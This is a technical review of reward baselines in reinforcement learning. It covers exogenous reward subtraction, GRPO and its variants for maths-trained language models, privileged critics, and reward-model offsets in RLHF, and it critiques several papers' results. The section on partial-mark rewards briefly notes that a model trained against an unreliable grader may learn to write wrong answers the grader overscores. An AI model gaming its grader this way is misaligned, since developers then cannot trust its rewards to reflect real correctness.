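| B | 24% | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| C | 26% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent learns to choose B and ranks A, the best setting, last. More data won't fix this, because the error is in the goal. The regression overstates A's effect because a customer who stays offline uses no capacity, while one who moves to another band still needs capacity there.

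The subtraction does less damage if it removes the same share of every action's effect. Removing half of each effect leaves the ranking of actions intact, but the agent needs about four times as many trials to detect the differences through the same noise. When actions work through different variables, though, the shares need not be equal, and the agent learns to prefer actions whose benefits the regression doesn't capture.

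The correlation test is supposed to prevent such mistakes, but it doesn't catch all of them. With one variable and one action, the partial correlation coefficient is a squared correlation, so a threshold of 0.05 accepts correlations up to about 0.22. If the variable keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next, an agent that repeats the same action eventually produces ten times the effect of a single step, enough to shift the variable by about one standard deviation of its normal range. The test can also miss nonlinear effects. If the action is −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability and the variable rises by the square of the action, the correlation between them is zero.

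The data may also show no sign of the agent's influence because the agent hasn't yet reached the states where it has any. Efroni, Foster and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* that an action may have a large effect on a variable only in a state that takes deliberate planning to reach. They conclude that testing first and exploring afterwards is not enough. The 2018 experiments followed roughly that order, collecting data for a fixed number of steps and then computing the split. Dietterich and colleagues listed the best way to explore for this purpose as an open question.

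Efroni and colleagues' algorithm, ExoRL, alternates the two. At each time step it builds a small set of policies that reach every controllable state about as often as possible, and uses them to gather data for the next test. The number of trials it needs grows with the number of controllable states but only with the logarithm of the number of variables. With 100 two-valued variables, of which the agent controls five, there are 32 controllable states, compared with about $10^{30}$ states in total. The guarantee assumes that for each reachable controllable state, some policy reaches it with at least a known minimum probability.

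ExoRL, however, solves a different problem, in which the exogenous variables don't affect the reward and are only distractions, like birds flying over a forest trail while someone walks along it. The algorithm keeps only variables that it can certify as endogenous. It may leave out some endogenous ones, but those it keeps are enough for a near-optimal policy.

Cleaning a reward requires the opposite caution, because removing an endogenous variable can change what the agent learns to do, while leaving in an exogenous one only adds noise. A careful designer would therefore subtract only variables shown to be exogenous. Efroni and colleagues show that this can be infeasible, since ruling out a very small effect of the agent on a variable may take an impractical amount of data.

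### Theory since 2018

By 2023, algorithms could separate exogenous from endogenous variables during training, with proofs of correctness for linear mixtures of the two. On a variety of synthetic problems, they found large exogenous parts and sped up learning substantially. Because the proofs cover only linear mixtures, the algorithms could still miss a nonlinear effect of the agent on a variable.

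Much of the later theory instead assumes the split is known and examines how much it helps. Wan and colleagues first show that the exogenous form alone rules out almost nothing, because any decision problem with finitely many states, actions and rewards can be written that way, for instance by letting a random draw fix in advance the outcome of every action in every state. The advantage comes from the simplicity of the exogenous part, which they measure by an effective dimension $r$.

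They then compute how much reward an agent must lose, relative to the best policy, while learning over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the loss grows as $Hr\sqrt{K}$ if the agent can't observe the exogenous variables and as $H\sqrt{rK}$ if it can. With an effective dimension $r$ of 100, observing them cuts the loss tenfold. Neither expression depends on the number of endogenous states or actions, which can be enormous in inventory problems. Maran and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on their bound's dependence on the number of exogenous states.

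In applied work, the designer usually specifies which part of the problem is exogenous. Maggiar, for example, includes a fixed-length history of outside observations in the state and assumes that the agent does not affect their distribution. Liang and colleagues treat customer demand as the exogenous part of an inventory problem.

Even there, the designer can make the same mistake as with the correlation test. A shop that runs out of stock records its sales but not the customers who left without buying, so its sales depend on how much it ordered. Wan and colleagues therefore treat demand as unobserved. An algorithm that used sales as a stand-in for demand would subtract part of the effect of the shop's own orders.

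## Maths questions for language models

The difficulty of a maths question doesn't depend on how a language model answers it, so, unlike a shop's sales, it is safe to subtract from the reward. Difficulty also has a large effect on the reward for every attempt at a question. Almost any attempt at an easy question earns full marks, while even careful reasoning about a very hard one usually earns nothing, so the raw reward mostly measures how hard the question was.

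Many developers now use maths questions to train language models to reason. The model writes out its working and a final answer. A program then checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose the model has a 90% chance of solving half the questions and a 10% chance of solving the rest. If the algorithm subtracts the overall average of 0.5, every advantage is +0.5 or −0.5, and the mean squared advantage is 0.25. If it subtracts each question's own success rate, the mean square falls to 0.09. The other 0.16 came from differences in difficulty. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the success rates, and researchers disagree about how to do that and how much estimation errors matter.

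### Comparing answers to the same question

Earlier systems used a critic, typically a second copy of the language model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without one. For each question:

1. The model writes $K$ separate answers, usually between 4 and 16.
2. The checking program gives each answer a reward $R_i$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward $\bar R$ from each $R_i$ and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
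4. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage.

The group mean breaks the rule for unbiased baselines, because it includes the reward of the answer under judgement. RLOO, a method from Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), uses the mean of the other $K-1$ answers instead. This leave-one-out baseline, $b_i$, is independent of answer $i$ because the model writes each answer separately. The two methods are closer than they look. The group mean is $\bar R = \frac{1}{K}R_i + \frac{K-1}{K}b_i$, so

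$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{K-1}{K}\,(R_i - b_i).$$

With eight answers per question, GRPO's centred advantage is exactly 7/8 of RLOO's for every answer. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) conclude in *LE CRITIQUE* that this bias is not much of a problem. A slightly larger step size would undo it. The factor would matter only if the number of answers varied between questions, because a question with two answers would count half as much as it should and one with sixteen would count 15/16 as much.

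The table shows the advantages in a group of eight before and after the division by the standard deviation.

| Right answers in the group | Answer | Mean subtracted | Leave-one-out | Mean subtracted, then divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | +0.875 | +1.000 | +2.65 |
| 1 | Wrong | −0.125 | −0.143 | −0.38 |
| 4 | Right | +0.500 | +0.571 | +1.00 |
| 4 | Wrong | −0.500 | −0.571 | −1.00 |
| 7 | Right | +0.125 | +0.143 | +0.38 |
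| 7 | Wrong | −0.875 | −1.000 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | All | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Is the group mean biased?

In January 2026, Yang, Chen and colleagues argued in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that group-based training gives too little credit to right answers on hard questions and too little blame to wrong answers on easy ones.

Take a question with a 10% success rate and eight answers. The chance that all eight are wrong is $0.9^8$, or 43%. Every advantage is then zero and the group teaches the model nothing. Yang and colleagues set such groups aside and examine the informative ones, which contain at least one right and one wrong answer. With success rate $p$, the mean reward in an informative group averages

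$$\frac{p-p^K}{1-(1-p)^K-p^K},$$

which is about 0.176 here instead of 0.10. The average advantage of a right answer is 0.79, when it should be 0.90.

Both numbers are correct, but the inflated mean doesn't explain the low advantage. Yang and colleagues' own formula for a right answer's average advantage in an informative group is

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1-p^{K-1}}.$$

The last denominator differs from 1 by one part in ten million, so the result is 7/8 of 0.90, the same constant as before. A right answer to a hard question is almost always in an informative group, so excluding the other groups barely changes its average.

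The effect of selection shows in the wrong answers, whose average advantage in informative groups is −0.168, more negative than the correct −0.10. In all-wrong groups it is zero. The average over both kinds of group is −0.0875, again 7/8 of the correct value, so the expected update over all groups is correct up to this constant factor. Yang and colleagues agree in their revised text, where they don't claim that the baseline is biased over all groups, although their title is much broader than their theorem.

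There is a more general way to see this. Since the scores of all possible answers average to zero, pushing towards right answers and pushing away from wrong ones move the parameters in the same average direction, which is the one that raises $p$. If right answers get an average advantage of $a_1$ and wrong answers $a_0$, the expected update is

$$(a_1-a_0)\,\nabla p.$$

As long as $a_1$ is larger than $a_0$, changing how the algorithm computes advantages from a group's right-or-wrong rewards can only change how much the question counts relative to other questions. With the plain group mean as the baseline, the gap $a_1-a_0$ is 7/8 at every level of difficulty.

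Yang and colleagues also looked for the effect in real training questions. From each of two maths datasets, they selected 50 questions that a model had answered correctly exactly once in eight attempts, then sampled 128 answers to each. The original group mean was too high if the true success rate was below 1/8, which was the case for 24 questions in one dataset and 15 in the other. For questions with exactly one wrong answer, the corresponding counts were 12 and 21 out of 50. None of the four counts is a majority, so the test shows that small groups are noisy, but not that they consistently err in the predicted direction.

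The selection can matter if the training system replaces discarded uninformative groups to keep its batches full. If the replacements come from freshly drawn questions, every question's expected contribution grows by the same factor, so the balance between questions stays the same. But if the system keeps sampling the same question until a group is informative, that question's weight is divided by the chance of an informative group. This multiplies the weight by 1.01 at a success rate of 50%, 1.76 at 10% and about 13 at 1%. Hard questions then count for more than they should, which is the opposite of the original complaint.

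When answers can earn partial marks, a filter that drops groups with nearly equal scores also drops small but real updates, and the remaining groups don't make up for them. Right-or-wrong rewards avoid this loss because a discarded group would have contributed nothing anyway. Yang and colleagues prove that filtering out groups with nearly equal scores can also bias the mean of the groups that remain.

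### Giving rare answers more weight

The correction that Yang and colleagues propose is called History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting, or HA-DW. It keeps a running estimate $C$ of the model's accuracy over recent batches and compares each group's mean with it. Each advantage is then multiplied by

$$\lambda\,e^{\pm|\bar R-C|},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant. In a group that scored below $C$, the exponent is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. In a group that scored above $C$, the signs are reversed. If recent accuracy is 50% and one answer in eight is right, HA-DW multiplies that answer's advantage by 1.45 and those of the wrong answers by 0.69, before applying $\lambda$.

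Yang and colleagues added HA-DW to GRPO and two of its variants, GSPO and DAPO, and tested each on three models: Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points across the nine combinations, and accuracy on two coding benchmarks rose by 1.6 to 3.4 points. The researchers compared several alternatives on the 4B model, where the maths averages were as follows.

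| Training method | Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GRPO, 8 answers | 46.5% |
| GRPO, 16 answers | 47.0% |
| GRPO with HA-DW, 8 answers | 48.7% |
| GRPO with HA-DW on hard questions only | 48.2% |
| GRPO with HA-DW, limited to the same number of generated tokens as GRPO | 48.0% |

HA-DW therefore helped more than doubling the number of answers did, and longer answers explain only part of the gain. The improvements were statistically significant over five independent runs (all p-values were below 0.01). On one benchmark split by difficulty, the gain came almost entirely from the hardest questions, where accuracy rose by 3.4%. When the researchers flipped the rewards of some hard questions, the advantage over GRPO shrank to 0.6 points (44.1% against 43.5%), which makes sense because HA-DW gives more weight to rare right answers.

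These results are good evidence that the reweighting helps, but weak evidence for the explanation. The formula for the expected update implies that HA-DW changes the balance between questions, which was already correct if the aim is to raise average accuracy. It also implies that, without the division by the standard deviation and with recent accuracy at 50%, questions with success rates of 10% and 90% each count about 28% more under HA-DW than one at 50%. Yang and colleagues don't intend the extra weight on the 90% question, because the method is supposed to reduce training on easy questions. HA-DW is better described as concentrating on questions where one outcome is rare, which may simply be a good way to use limited training.

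### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO gives hard questions extra weight because it divides by the group's standard deviation. A lone right answer among eight gets an advantage of 2.65, while a right answer in an evenly split group gets 1. Lone right answers are rare, so the effect on a whole question is much smaller. With eight answers, the gap $a_1-a_0$ between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is about 2.33 at a success rate of 10% and 1.86 at 50%, so the harder question counts 1.25 times as much. A question with a 1% success rate counts 1.41 times as much as one at 50%.

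The effect grows with the size of the group. In a very large group, the standard deviation approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the question. A question the model solves 10% of the time then counts 1.67 times as much as one it solves 50% of the time, and a question it solves 1% of the time counts five times as much. Questions with success rates of 90% and 99% get the same weights as those at 10% and 1%, respectively. Training therefore maximises a quantity other than the average success rate, one in which a one-point improvement is worth most on questions the model almost always fails or almost always solves.

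Liu and colleagues objected on this basis in 2025 and proposed a modified algorithm, Dr. GRPO. *Shrinking the Variance* (2026) summarises the debate by saying that the division biases the objective without improving performance, and that later large-scale work has found that developers can leave it out. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, who wrote the paper, therefore leave it out of their main experiments.

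The usual argument for dividing each question's advantages by their standard deviation is that it keeps training stable. Without the division, the mean squared advantage is 0.25 in an evenly split group of eight but only 0.11 in a group with one right answer, so updates shrink when most questions in a batch are very hard or very easy. With it, the mean square is 1 in every group that has both right and wrong answers. Yang and colleagues describe steadier updates as the main effect of the division, and they use it in their GRPO and GSPO runs. But a system could also keep training stable by dividing every advantage in a batch by the same number, which would preserve the balance between the questions in that batch.

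A developer might also want the extra weight on hard questions, since a rare right answer may show the model a method it seldom uses. That is reasonable, though it would be better to choose the weights explicitly than to get them as a side effect of rescaling. The division also sets the weights imprecisely. Yang and colleagues prove that small groups understate the normalised advantage of right answers to hard questions. At a success rate of 10%, the exact value would be 3, but groups of eight give an average of 2.09. If the goal is average accuracy, this error helps, because it keeps the weights closer to equal.

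Dr. GRPO removes a second division. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token of a 4,000-token wrong answer gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in a 1,000-token wrong answer. Training therefore discourages long mistakes less than short ones. This problem is unrelated to the baseline, but discussions of the algorithm often cover the two divisions together.

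### When the best answer is still wrong

A wrong answer can score above the group mean if the reward gives partial marks, but not if it only marks answers right or wrong. Suppose four answers to a question are all wrong and score 0, 0, 1 and 3 out of 10. The mean is 1, so the advantages are −1, −1, 0 and +2, and the update makes the last answer more likely even though it is wrong.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the marks measure. If an answer that scores 3 contains half of a valid method, reinforcing it helps the model learn to solve problems it can't yet finish. But if the grader is unreliable, the model may learn to write wrong answers that the grader scores too highly.

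In *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the concern is with grades of the unreliable kind. The remedy is to stop the baseline from falling below the lowest reward that counts as correct, $R_{\min}$:

$$b = \max(R_{\min},\,\bar R).$$

With a pass mark of 5, the four wrong answers above get advantages of −5, −5, −4 and −2. No failed answer can get a positive advantage, and the least bad one gets the smallest penalty. Once the group mean exceeds the pass mark, the method is identical to GRPO with the mean subtracted.

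Garg and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B as a judge. The model saw a coding or maths question with two candidate answers, and rated its confidence in each at −2, −1, 1 or 2. The reward depended on how far the correct candidate's rating exceeded the other's. It was 1 or 0.5 if the model preferred the correct candidate and −1 or −2 otherwise, and outputs with a reward below 0 counted as failures. In one representative batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of the model's outputs failed but still had a positive advantage. In one example, the model preferred the wrong program and earned −1, but the group mean was −1.125, so the output's advantage was +0.125. CoRPO would have given it an advantage of −1.

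The results were mixed. The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts, both on the subject the judge had trained on and on the other subject.

| Training subject | Test subject | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Maths | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Maths | Maths | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Maths | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

GRPO did better on the subject used in training, and CoRPO did better on the other, though after maths training the difference was only 0.2 points. Garg and colleagues interpret this as a sign that GRPO overfits, but one set of such small transfer gains is suggestive at best. The share of hard coding questions that the GRPO judge got right at least once in 16 attempts fell from 87.0% midway through training to 81.7% at the end, while CoRPO's rose from 75.6% to 80.9%.

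Using the pass mark as the baseline also changes training less than the signs of the advantages suggest. Suppose a policy gives each of the four wrong answers a probability of one quarter, with a separate logit for each. Sampling any answer then lowers its logit but raises the others. The average change in an answer's logit depends on its advantage minus the average advantage of −4. These differences are −1, −1, 0 and +2, as before. The best wrong answer still becomes more likely on average, because a constant baseline doesn't change the expected update.

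If CoRPO improves transfer, the reason is probably its effect on individual updates. Garg and colleagues point to the earlier finding that baselines can help by making updates less aggressive. Their method penalises failures more heavily early in training, when about 70% of outputs are in groups whose mean falls below the pass mark. It also gives less credit to rare successes. If one output earns 1 and seven earn −1, GRPO's centred advantage for the success is +1.75 and CoRPO's is +1. HA-DW gives rare successes more credit, and its developers also report gains. The two sets of experiments used different tasks and rewards, so they don't show which approach is better, but they suggest that neither fixes a basic flaw in the group mean.

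CoRPO also adds some real bias on questions where the group mean is sometimes above the pass mark and sometimes below it. An answer's own reward can determine which baseline applies, so the effect is no longer a constant factor. Using the mean of the other answers in the formula would avoid this.

### Borrowing from other questions

A simpler weakness of the group mean is that it averages very few answers. With $K$ answers, the leave-one-out baseline has a variance of $p(1-p)/(K-1)$ around the true success rate $p$. At a success rate of 50%, its standard error is 0.19 with eight answers and 0.13 with sixteen. If gradient length is unrelated to reward, replacing the leave-one-out baseline with a perfect one would lower the mean squared advantage by a fraction $1/K$, which is 25% with four answers and 12.5% with eight.

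Zeng and colleagues recover part of this by using the rest of the batch. A typical batch contains many questions with only a few answers each. If most of them have similar success rates, then the average over all questions says something useful about each one. Their baseline for an answer is

$$b = (1-\lambda)\,b_{\text{question}} + \lambda\,b_{\text{batch}},$$

where $b_{\text{question}}$ is the mean of the other answers to the same question, and $b_{\text{batch}}$ is the mean over all other questions. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it moves each separate estimate towards a common value. The idea goes back to Stein, who showed in the 1950s that when estimating three or more averages at once, shrinking them can reduce the total error even if they have nothing to do with each other.

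For $n$ questions, the best weight is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{v}{v+s},$$

where $v$ is the average variance of the leave-one-out means and $s$ is the variance of the true success rates across questions. Take 64 questions with four answers each. If half have a success rate of 90% and half 10%, then $v$ is 0.03 and $s$ is 0.16, so $\lambda^*$ is only 0.16 and shrinkage changes little. If the success rates are 60% and 40% instead, $v$ is 0.08 and $s$ is 0.01, and $\lambda^*$ rises to 0.88. The mean squared advantage then falls by about 22%, most of the possible 25%.

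Shrinkage makes the baseline a biased estimate of a question's success rate, since it raises the estimate for hard questions and lowers it for easy ones. The gradient is still unbiased because the baseline for each answer doesn't depend on that answer. The algorithm leaves the answer out of the question's mean, and leaves the whole question out when it computes the batch mean and $\lambda$.

With 64 questions and four answers each in training, shrinkage improved the accuracy of two Qwen2.5 maths models by 2.3% to 5.5% relative to RLOO. Gains on logic puzzles ranged from 4.8% to 15.2%. Zeng and colleagues also compared shrinkage with five other baselines that need no critic, using a 0.5-billion-parameter model, school-level maths problems and five random seeds per setting. Shrinkage gave the highest accuracy with two, four and eight answers per question (55.2%, 57.3% and 58.9%), ahead of the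 best alternative by 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6 points. The weight $\lambda$ was lower with more answers per question, as the formula predicts, and it also fell during training.

The measured variance of the gradient fell by 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1% in four experiments. The 67.1% reduction is hard to attribute to the baseline alone, because even with only two answers per question, a perfect baseline would lower the mean squared advantage by at most half. Gradient lengths that vary with the reward could explain some of the difference. The comparison is also between separate training runs, so the two models already differed when the variance was measured. The accuracy results are better evidence for the method than these reductions.

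### Critics that see the answer

Another limitation of a group baseline is that it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a model makes a fatal mistake halfway through a long calculation, the tokens after the mistake are penalised as much as the mistake itself. A critic can avoid this by predicting the reward again at each token. Once the answer has gone wrong, the critic's prediction drops towards zero, and so does the advantage of the later tokens. A critic can also work with a single answer per question, whereas with a group the update has to wait for the slowest answer.

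A critic has to predict whether half-finished reasoning will succeed, which is almost as hard as solving the problem. In August 2026, Venkatraman and colleagues at the French company Mistral AI proposed making this prediction easier by giving the critic information that the policy doesn't have. Their privileged value function can take as input the reference solution or, if there is none, the model's other answers to the same question and their rewards. The load-balancing baseline used the same principle by taking future job arrivals as input.

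The extra information $z$ causes no bias if it is independent of the next token, given the text so far. A reference solution that existed before the model began to write meets this condition, as do other answers that the model wrote separately. The rest of the answer being judged and the checker's verdict on it do not meet the condition. Most of what follows in a written answer is the agent's own work, unlike the job arrivals in server scheduling.

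Giving the solution to the critic is also safer than self-distillation, which trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has been given the solution. The copy may produce steps that make sense only to someone who already knows the answer, and imitating it changes the goal of training. A critic used only as a baseline does not change that goal, however it uses the solution.

An ordinary critic can still be worse than the group mean, especially early in training when it has seen little data. TETHER, the second method from Venkatraman and colleagues, mixes the two:

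$$b_t = (1-\rho)\,b_{\text{group}} + \rho\,V_t,$$

where $b_{\text{group}}$ is the leave-one-out mean and $V_t$ is an ordinary critic's prediction at token $t$. Training starts with $\rho = 0$, so the first updates use only the group. After each batch, the algorithm finds the $\rho$ that would have predicted the rewards best and moves a running average of $\rho$ towards it. It uses the new value only from the next batch onwards, because otherwise the baseline would depend on the rewards it is compared with.

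Mixing the group mean and the critic can give a lower error than using either alone. If the group mean has a squared error of 0.03, the critic has 0.01 and their errors are unrelated, the best $\rho$ is 0.75 and the mixture has a squared error of 0.0075. In the experiments, $\rho$ usually settled well between 0 and 1, so both the group mean and the critic contributed.

The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on every task except MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematical proofs. That model learned nothing on MiniF2F, so the researchers used Qwen3.5-4B instead. The other tasks were Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles; CodeIO, in which the model predicts a program's input or output; and Sudoku, in which it fills in one cell per turn. The researchers ran each setting with two or three random seeds. The table ranks the methods by reward at the end of training.

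| Task | Answers per question | Privileged information | Ranking with the privileged critic | Result of TETHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | 1 | Correct answer | Privileged critic, ordinary critic | Not applicable |
| Reasoning Gym | 8 | Correct answer | Privileged critic, ordinary critic, group mean | Above both |
| CodeIO | 4 | Other three answers and their rewards | Privileged critic, group mean, ordinary critic | Level with the group mean, above the ordinary critic |
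| Sudoku | 4 | Solved grid | Privileged critic, group mean, ordinary critic | Below the group mean, above the ordinary critic |
| MiniF2F | 4 | Not tested | Not tested | Above both |

The privileged critic performed best in every setting where the researchers tested it. Its lead over the ordinary critic was largest in Sudoku, where judging a half-filled grid without the solution means solving much of the puzzle, and smallest in Reasoning Gym with eight answers. The improvement in its predictions over the ordinary critic's was also largest in Sudoku and smallest in that Reasoning Gym setting, which supports the explanation that lower variance caused the gains. The CodeIO result is perhaps the most useful, because other answers are available for any task that uses groups, even one without a reference solution.

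TETHER's results are less uniform. It beat the ordinary critic in all four tasks but did worse than the plain group mean in Sudoku. Yet $\rho$ ended highest in Sudoku, so by then the ordinary critic was predicting rewards well. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the runs using the critic alone were set back because they relied on it at the start, when it was still poor.

The critic runs used two more machines than the group-mean runs, which used two to four depending on the task. Each machine had eight H200 processors. The comparison matched the number of answers but not the total computing power, so developers could have used the extra machines for something else, such as generating more answers. The rankings also come from rewards during training, and the models had only 4 billion parameters.

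The unbiased setting may not be the best one. In a further test on Reasoning Gym, Venkatraman and colleagues let the critic's later predictions replace a small part of the final reward. In an answer of 8,192 tokens, about 40% of the final reward signal still reached the first token. This change introduced bias, but both the ordinary and the privileged critic did significantly better than in the unbiased setting.

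## Reward models trained on human preferences

No program can check whether an apology is tactful or a summary is clear. For tasks like these, developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model's usual training doesn't fix the zero point of its scores, so the zero point can differ for every prompt.

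### Fitting scores to choices

Annotators read a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The standard way to fit the scores, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives, uses the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Each answer has a strength $e^{r}$, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths:

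$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the annotator preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$, which is small when the model gave the preferred answer a much higher score.

If both scores are shifted by any number $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, their difference stays the same, and so does the loss. The table shows two reward models that differ only in this offset.

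| Prompt | Answer | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 | Predicted chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an apology | A | 3 | 3 | 73% |
| Write an apology | B | 2 | 2 | 27% |
| Fix a bug | C | 1 | 6 | 88% |
| Fix a bug | D | −1 | 4 | 12% |

If annotators preferred A and C, both models have a total loss of 0.44. But model 1 scores the apology A above the bug fix C, while model 2 scores C above A. More comparisons of the same kind can't distinguish the two models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

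### The offset as a common factor

When training uses raw scores, the offset affects every answer to a prompt equally, as difficulty did for maths questions. Suppose the policy has a single logit and gives C and D a probability of one half each. The true gradient is 0.5 under either reward model. With model 1 and no baseline, the update is +0.5 whichever answer the policy writes. With model 2, it is +3 for C and −2 for D. The variance is then 6.25, even though both models predict the same human preferences.

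The most common remedy is a critic, which has to learn the offset of each prompt. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that PPO can make different updates from two equivalent reward models if the critic starts with the same initial values. The difference disappears once the critic has learned the offset. The paper's method samples two answers to each prompt and uses only the difference between their scores. Before clipping and reweighting, this is the leave-one-out baseline with two answers. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the method's answers to PPO's 57% of the time.

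Developers also normalise scores by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. This doesn't remove the offset, because it subtracts the same number for every prompt. Under model 2 the overall mean is 3.75, so both apologies look bad and both bug fixes look good.

A third remedy is to subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, because that score contains the same offset. GRPO does this by subtracting the mean score of a group of answers from the current policy. The reference can also be an answer that a person or an earlier model wrote.

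### Contrastive rewards

In 2024, Shen, Zhang and colleagues used references from the starting model in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*. Before reinforcement learning begins, the starting model writes $k$ answers to each training prompt, and the reward model scores them. During training, a new answer earns

$$r(x,y) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x,y_j^{\text{base}}).$$

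PPO then trains the model on this reward, using a critic and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The baseline answers never change, so the system only has to generate and score them once.

The researchers compared the contrastive method with ordinary PPO, using Llama 7B as the starting model. The table gives the shares of prompts on which it won, tied and lost against PPO.

| Task | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4, with people settling ties |
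|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 21.7 / 67.6 / 10.7% | 32.4 / 52.9 / 14.7% |
| Helpful dialogue | 20.6 / 68.6 / 10.8% | 58.0 / 7.0 / 35.0% |
| Summaries | 39.0 / 49.0 / 12.0% | 59.0 / 13.0 / 31.0% |
| Safety dialogue | 24.7 / 58.3 / 17.6% | 36.7 / 32.7 / 30.6% |

In the second column, which Shen and colleagues call human evaluation, three annotators judged only the cases where GPT-4's verdict was a tie or changed when the answers were swapped, so the two columns are not independent. With about 100 prompts in each of the first three tasks, the 95% margin of error on the lead is 11 to 18 points. The leads of 11 and 10 points in GPT-4's verdicts on the first two tasks do not exceed that margin.

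Some of the figures are also unreliable. The second-column result for helpful dialogue repeats the figures for a different comparison on summaries. Elsewhere the paper gives the dialogue result as 48.0 / 22.5 / 29.5%, which cuts the lead from 23 points to 18.5. The second-column figures for summaries add up to 103%. In a test of smaller $k$, the paper marks the summary results with one and three baseline answers as gains, but they are losses of 3 and 15 points if read in the same order as the other rows.

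Other measures mostly favour the contrastive version, but by widely varying amounts. One outside reward model scored its responses above PPO's on 54%, 74% and 52% of prompts in three datasets, and another did so on 77%, 76% and 76%. With a Mistral 7B model, the average success rate of attempts to elicit dangerous answers fell from 11.6% to 4.3%, while the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation skills, barely changed (6.88 to 6.90). The method probably helped, but this evidence does not support a typical gain as large as the 20% that Shen and colleagues claim for the human evaluation.

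### Testing the explanation

Shen and colleagues say that the subtraction penalises uncertain scores, makes training robust to the reward model's errors, encourages improvement over the starting model, adjusts for difficulty and reduces variance. But the subtracted number is the same for every answer to a prompt, so by the proof for action-independent baselines it can't change the expected update. Of these benefits, only the reduced variance follows directly from the subtraction.

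The case for the others rests on a theorem about rewards of 0 and 1. Let $p$ be the chance that a new answer is truly good, $c_0$ the chance that the reward model passes a bad answer, $c_1$ the chance that it fails a good one, and $q$ the chance that the new answer and a baseline answer get different scores. According to the theorem, the average contrastive reward is

$$(1-c_0-c_1)\,q\,(2p-1).$$

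This is wrong at the first step of training, when the new and baseline answers come from the same model. If the model samples them in the same way, the average difference is zero. But with a perfect reward model and $p = 0.8$, $q$ is 0.32 and the formula gives 0.192.

The proof requires the two scores to agree equally often whether the new answer is good or bad. In this example, they agree 80% of the time when it is good and 20% when it is bad. The stated assumption, that the two scores are independent given the new answer's quality, holds here but doesn't imply equal agreement rates. The proof also swaps $c_0$ and $c_1$ in two places, which is harmless only if they are equal.

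A correct formula for the average reward wouldn't help much either, because the update depends on how the reward differs between answers to the same prompt. If the error rates depend only on whether an answer is good, a good answer earns $1-c_1$ on average and a bad one $c_0$. The expected update is therefore

$$(1-c_0-c_1)\,\nabla p.$$

With both error rates at 10%, the update shrinks to 80% of its proper size, and with both at 40% it shrinks to 20%. Training therefore gives less weight to prompts on which the reward model is unreliable, but ordinary PPO does this too. Ordinary PPO also shares the robustness, since if the error rates are equal across prompts, every update shrinks by the same factor with or without the subtraction.

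The factor $2p-1$ is supposed to reduce the weight of hard prompts, but Shen and colleagues report that their method helped most on prompts where the starting model scored poorly. Those prompts weren't necessarily hard, because sorting prompts by raw score also sorts them partly by offset.

If the method does work, the gains must come from somewhere else in the training system. There are several candidates.

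A perfect critic would cancel the subtraction by learning to predict a lower return. A real critic makes errors, and removing the offset gives it less to learn. Suppose the average score varies between prompts with a variance of 4, and scores for the same prompt vary with a variance of 2. Subtracting the score of one baseline answer reduces the variance of the term shared by all answers to a prompt from 4 to 2, and subtracting the mean score of five reduces it to 0.4. This fits the finding that more baseline answers generally worked better. But the critics in these experiments started as copies of the reward model, which already contains the offset, so the subtraction may have made them less accurate at first.

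Because PPO clips updates, a baseline that reduces variance can also change the average update. Once a token's probability has moved by 20% in the direction its advantage favours, PPO's objective gives no further incentive to move it that way. The baseline can change the sign of the advantage, and therefore which updates PPO clips. Together with critic error, this could change how much hard prompts influence training, though not necessarily for the better.

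The largest effect may come from a rescaling step. Shen and colleagues found that dividing rewards by their running standard deviation slowed learning, and dropped it. They then multiplied the contrastive reward by

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{running mean of the raw reward}}{\text{running mean of the contrastive reward}}.$$

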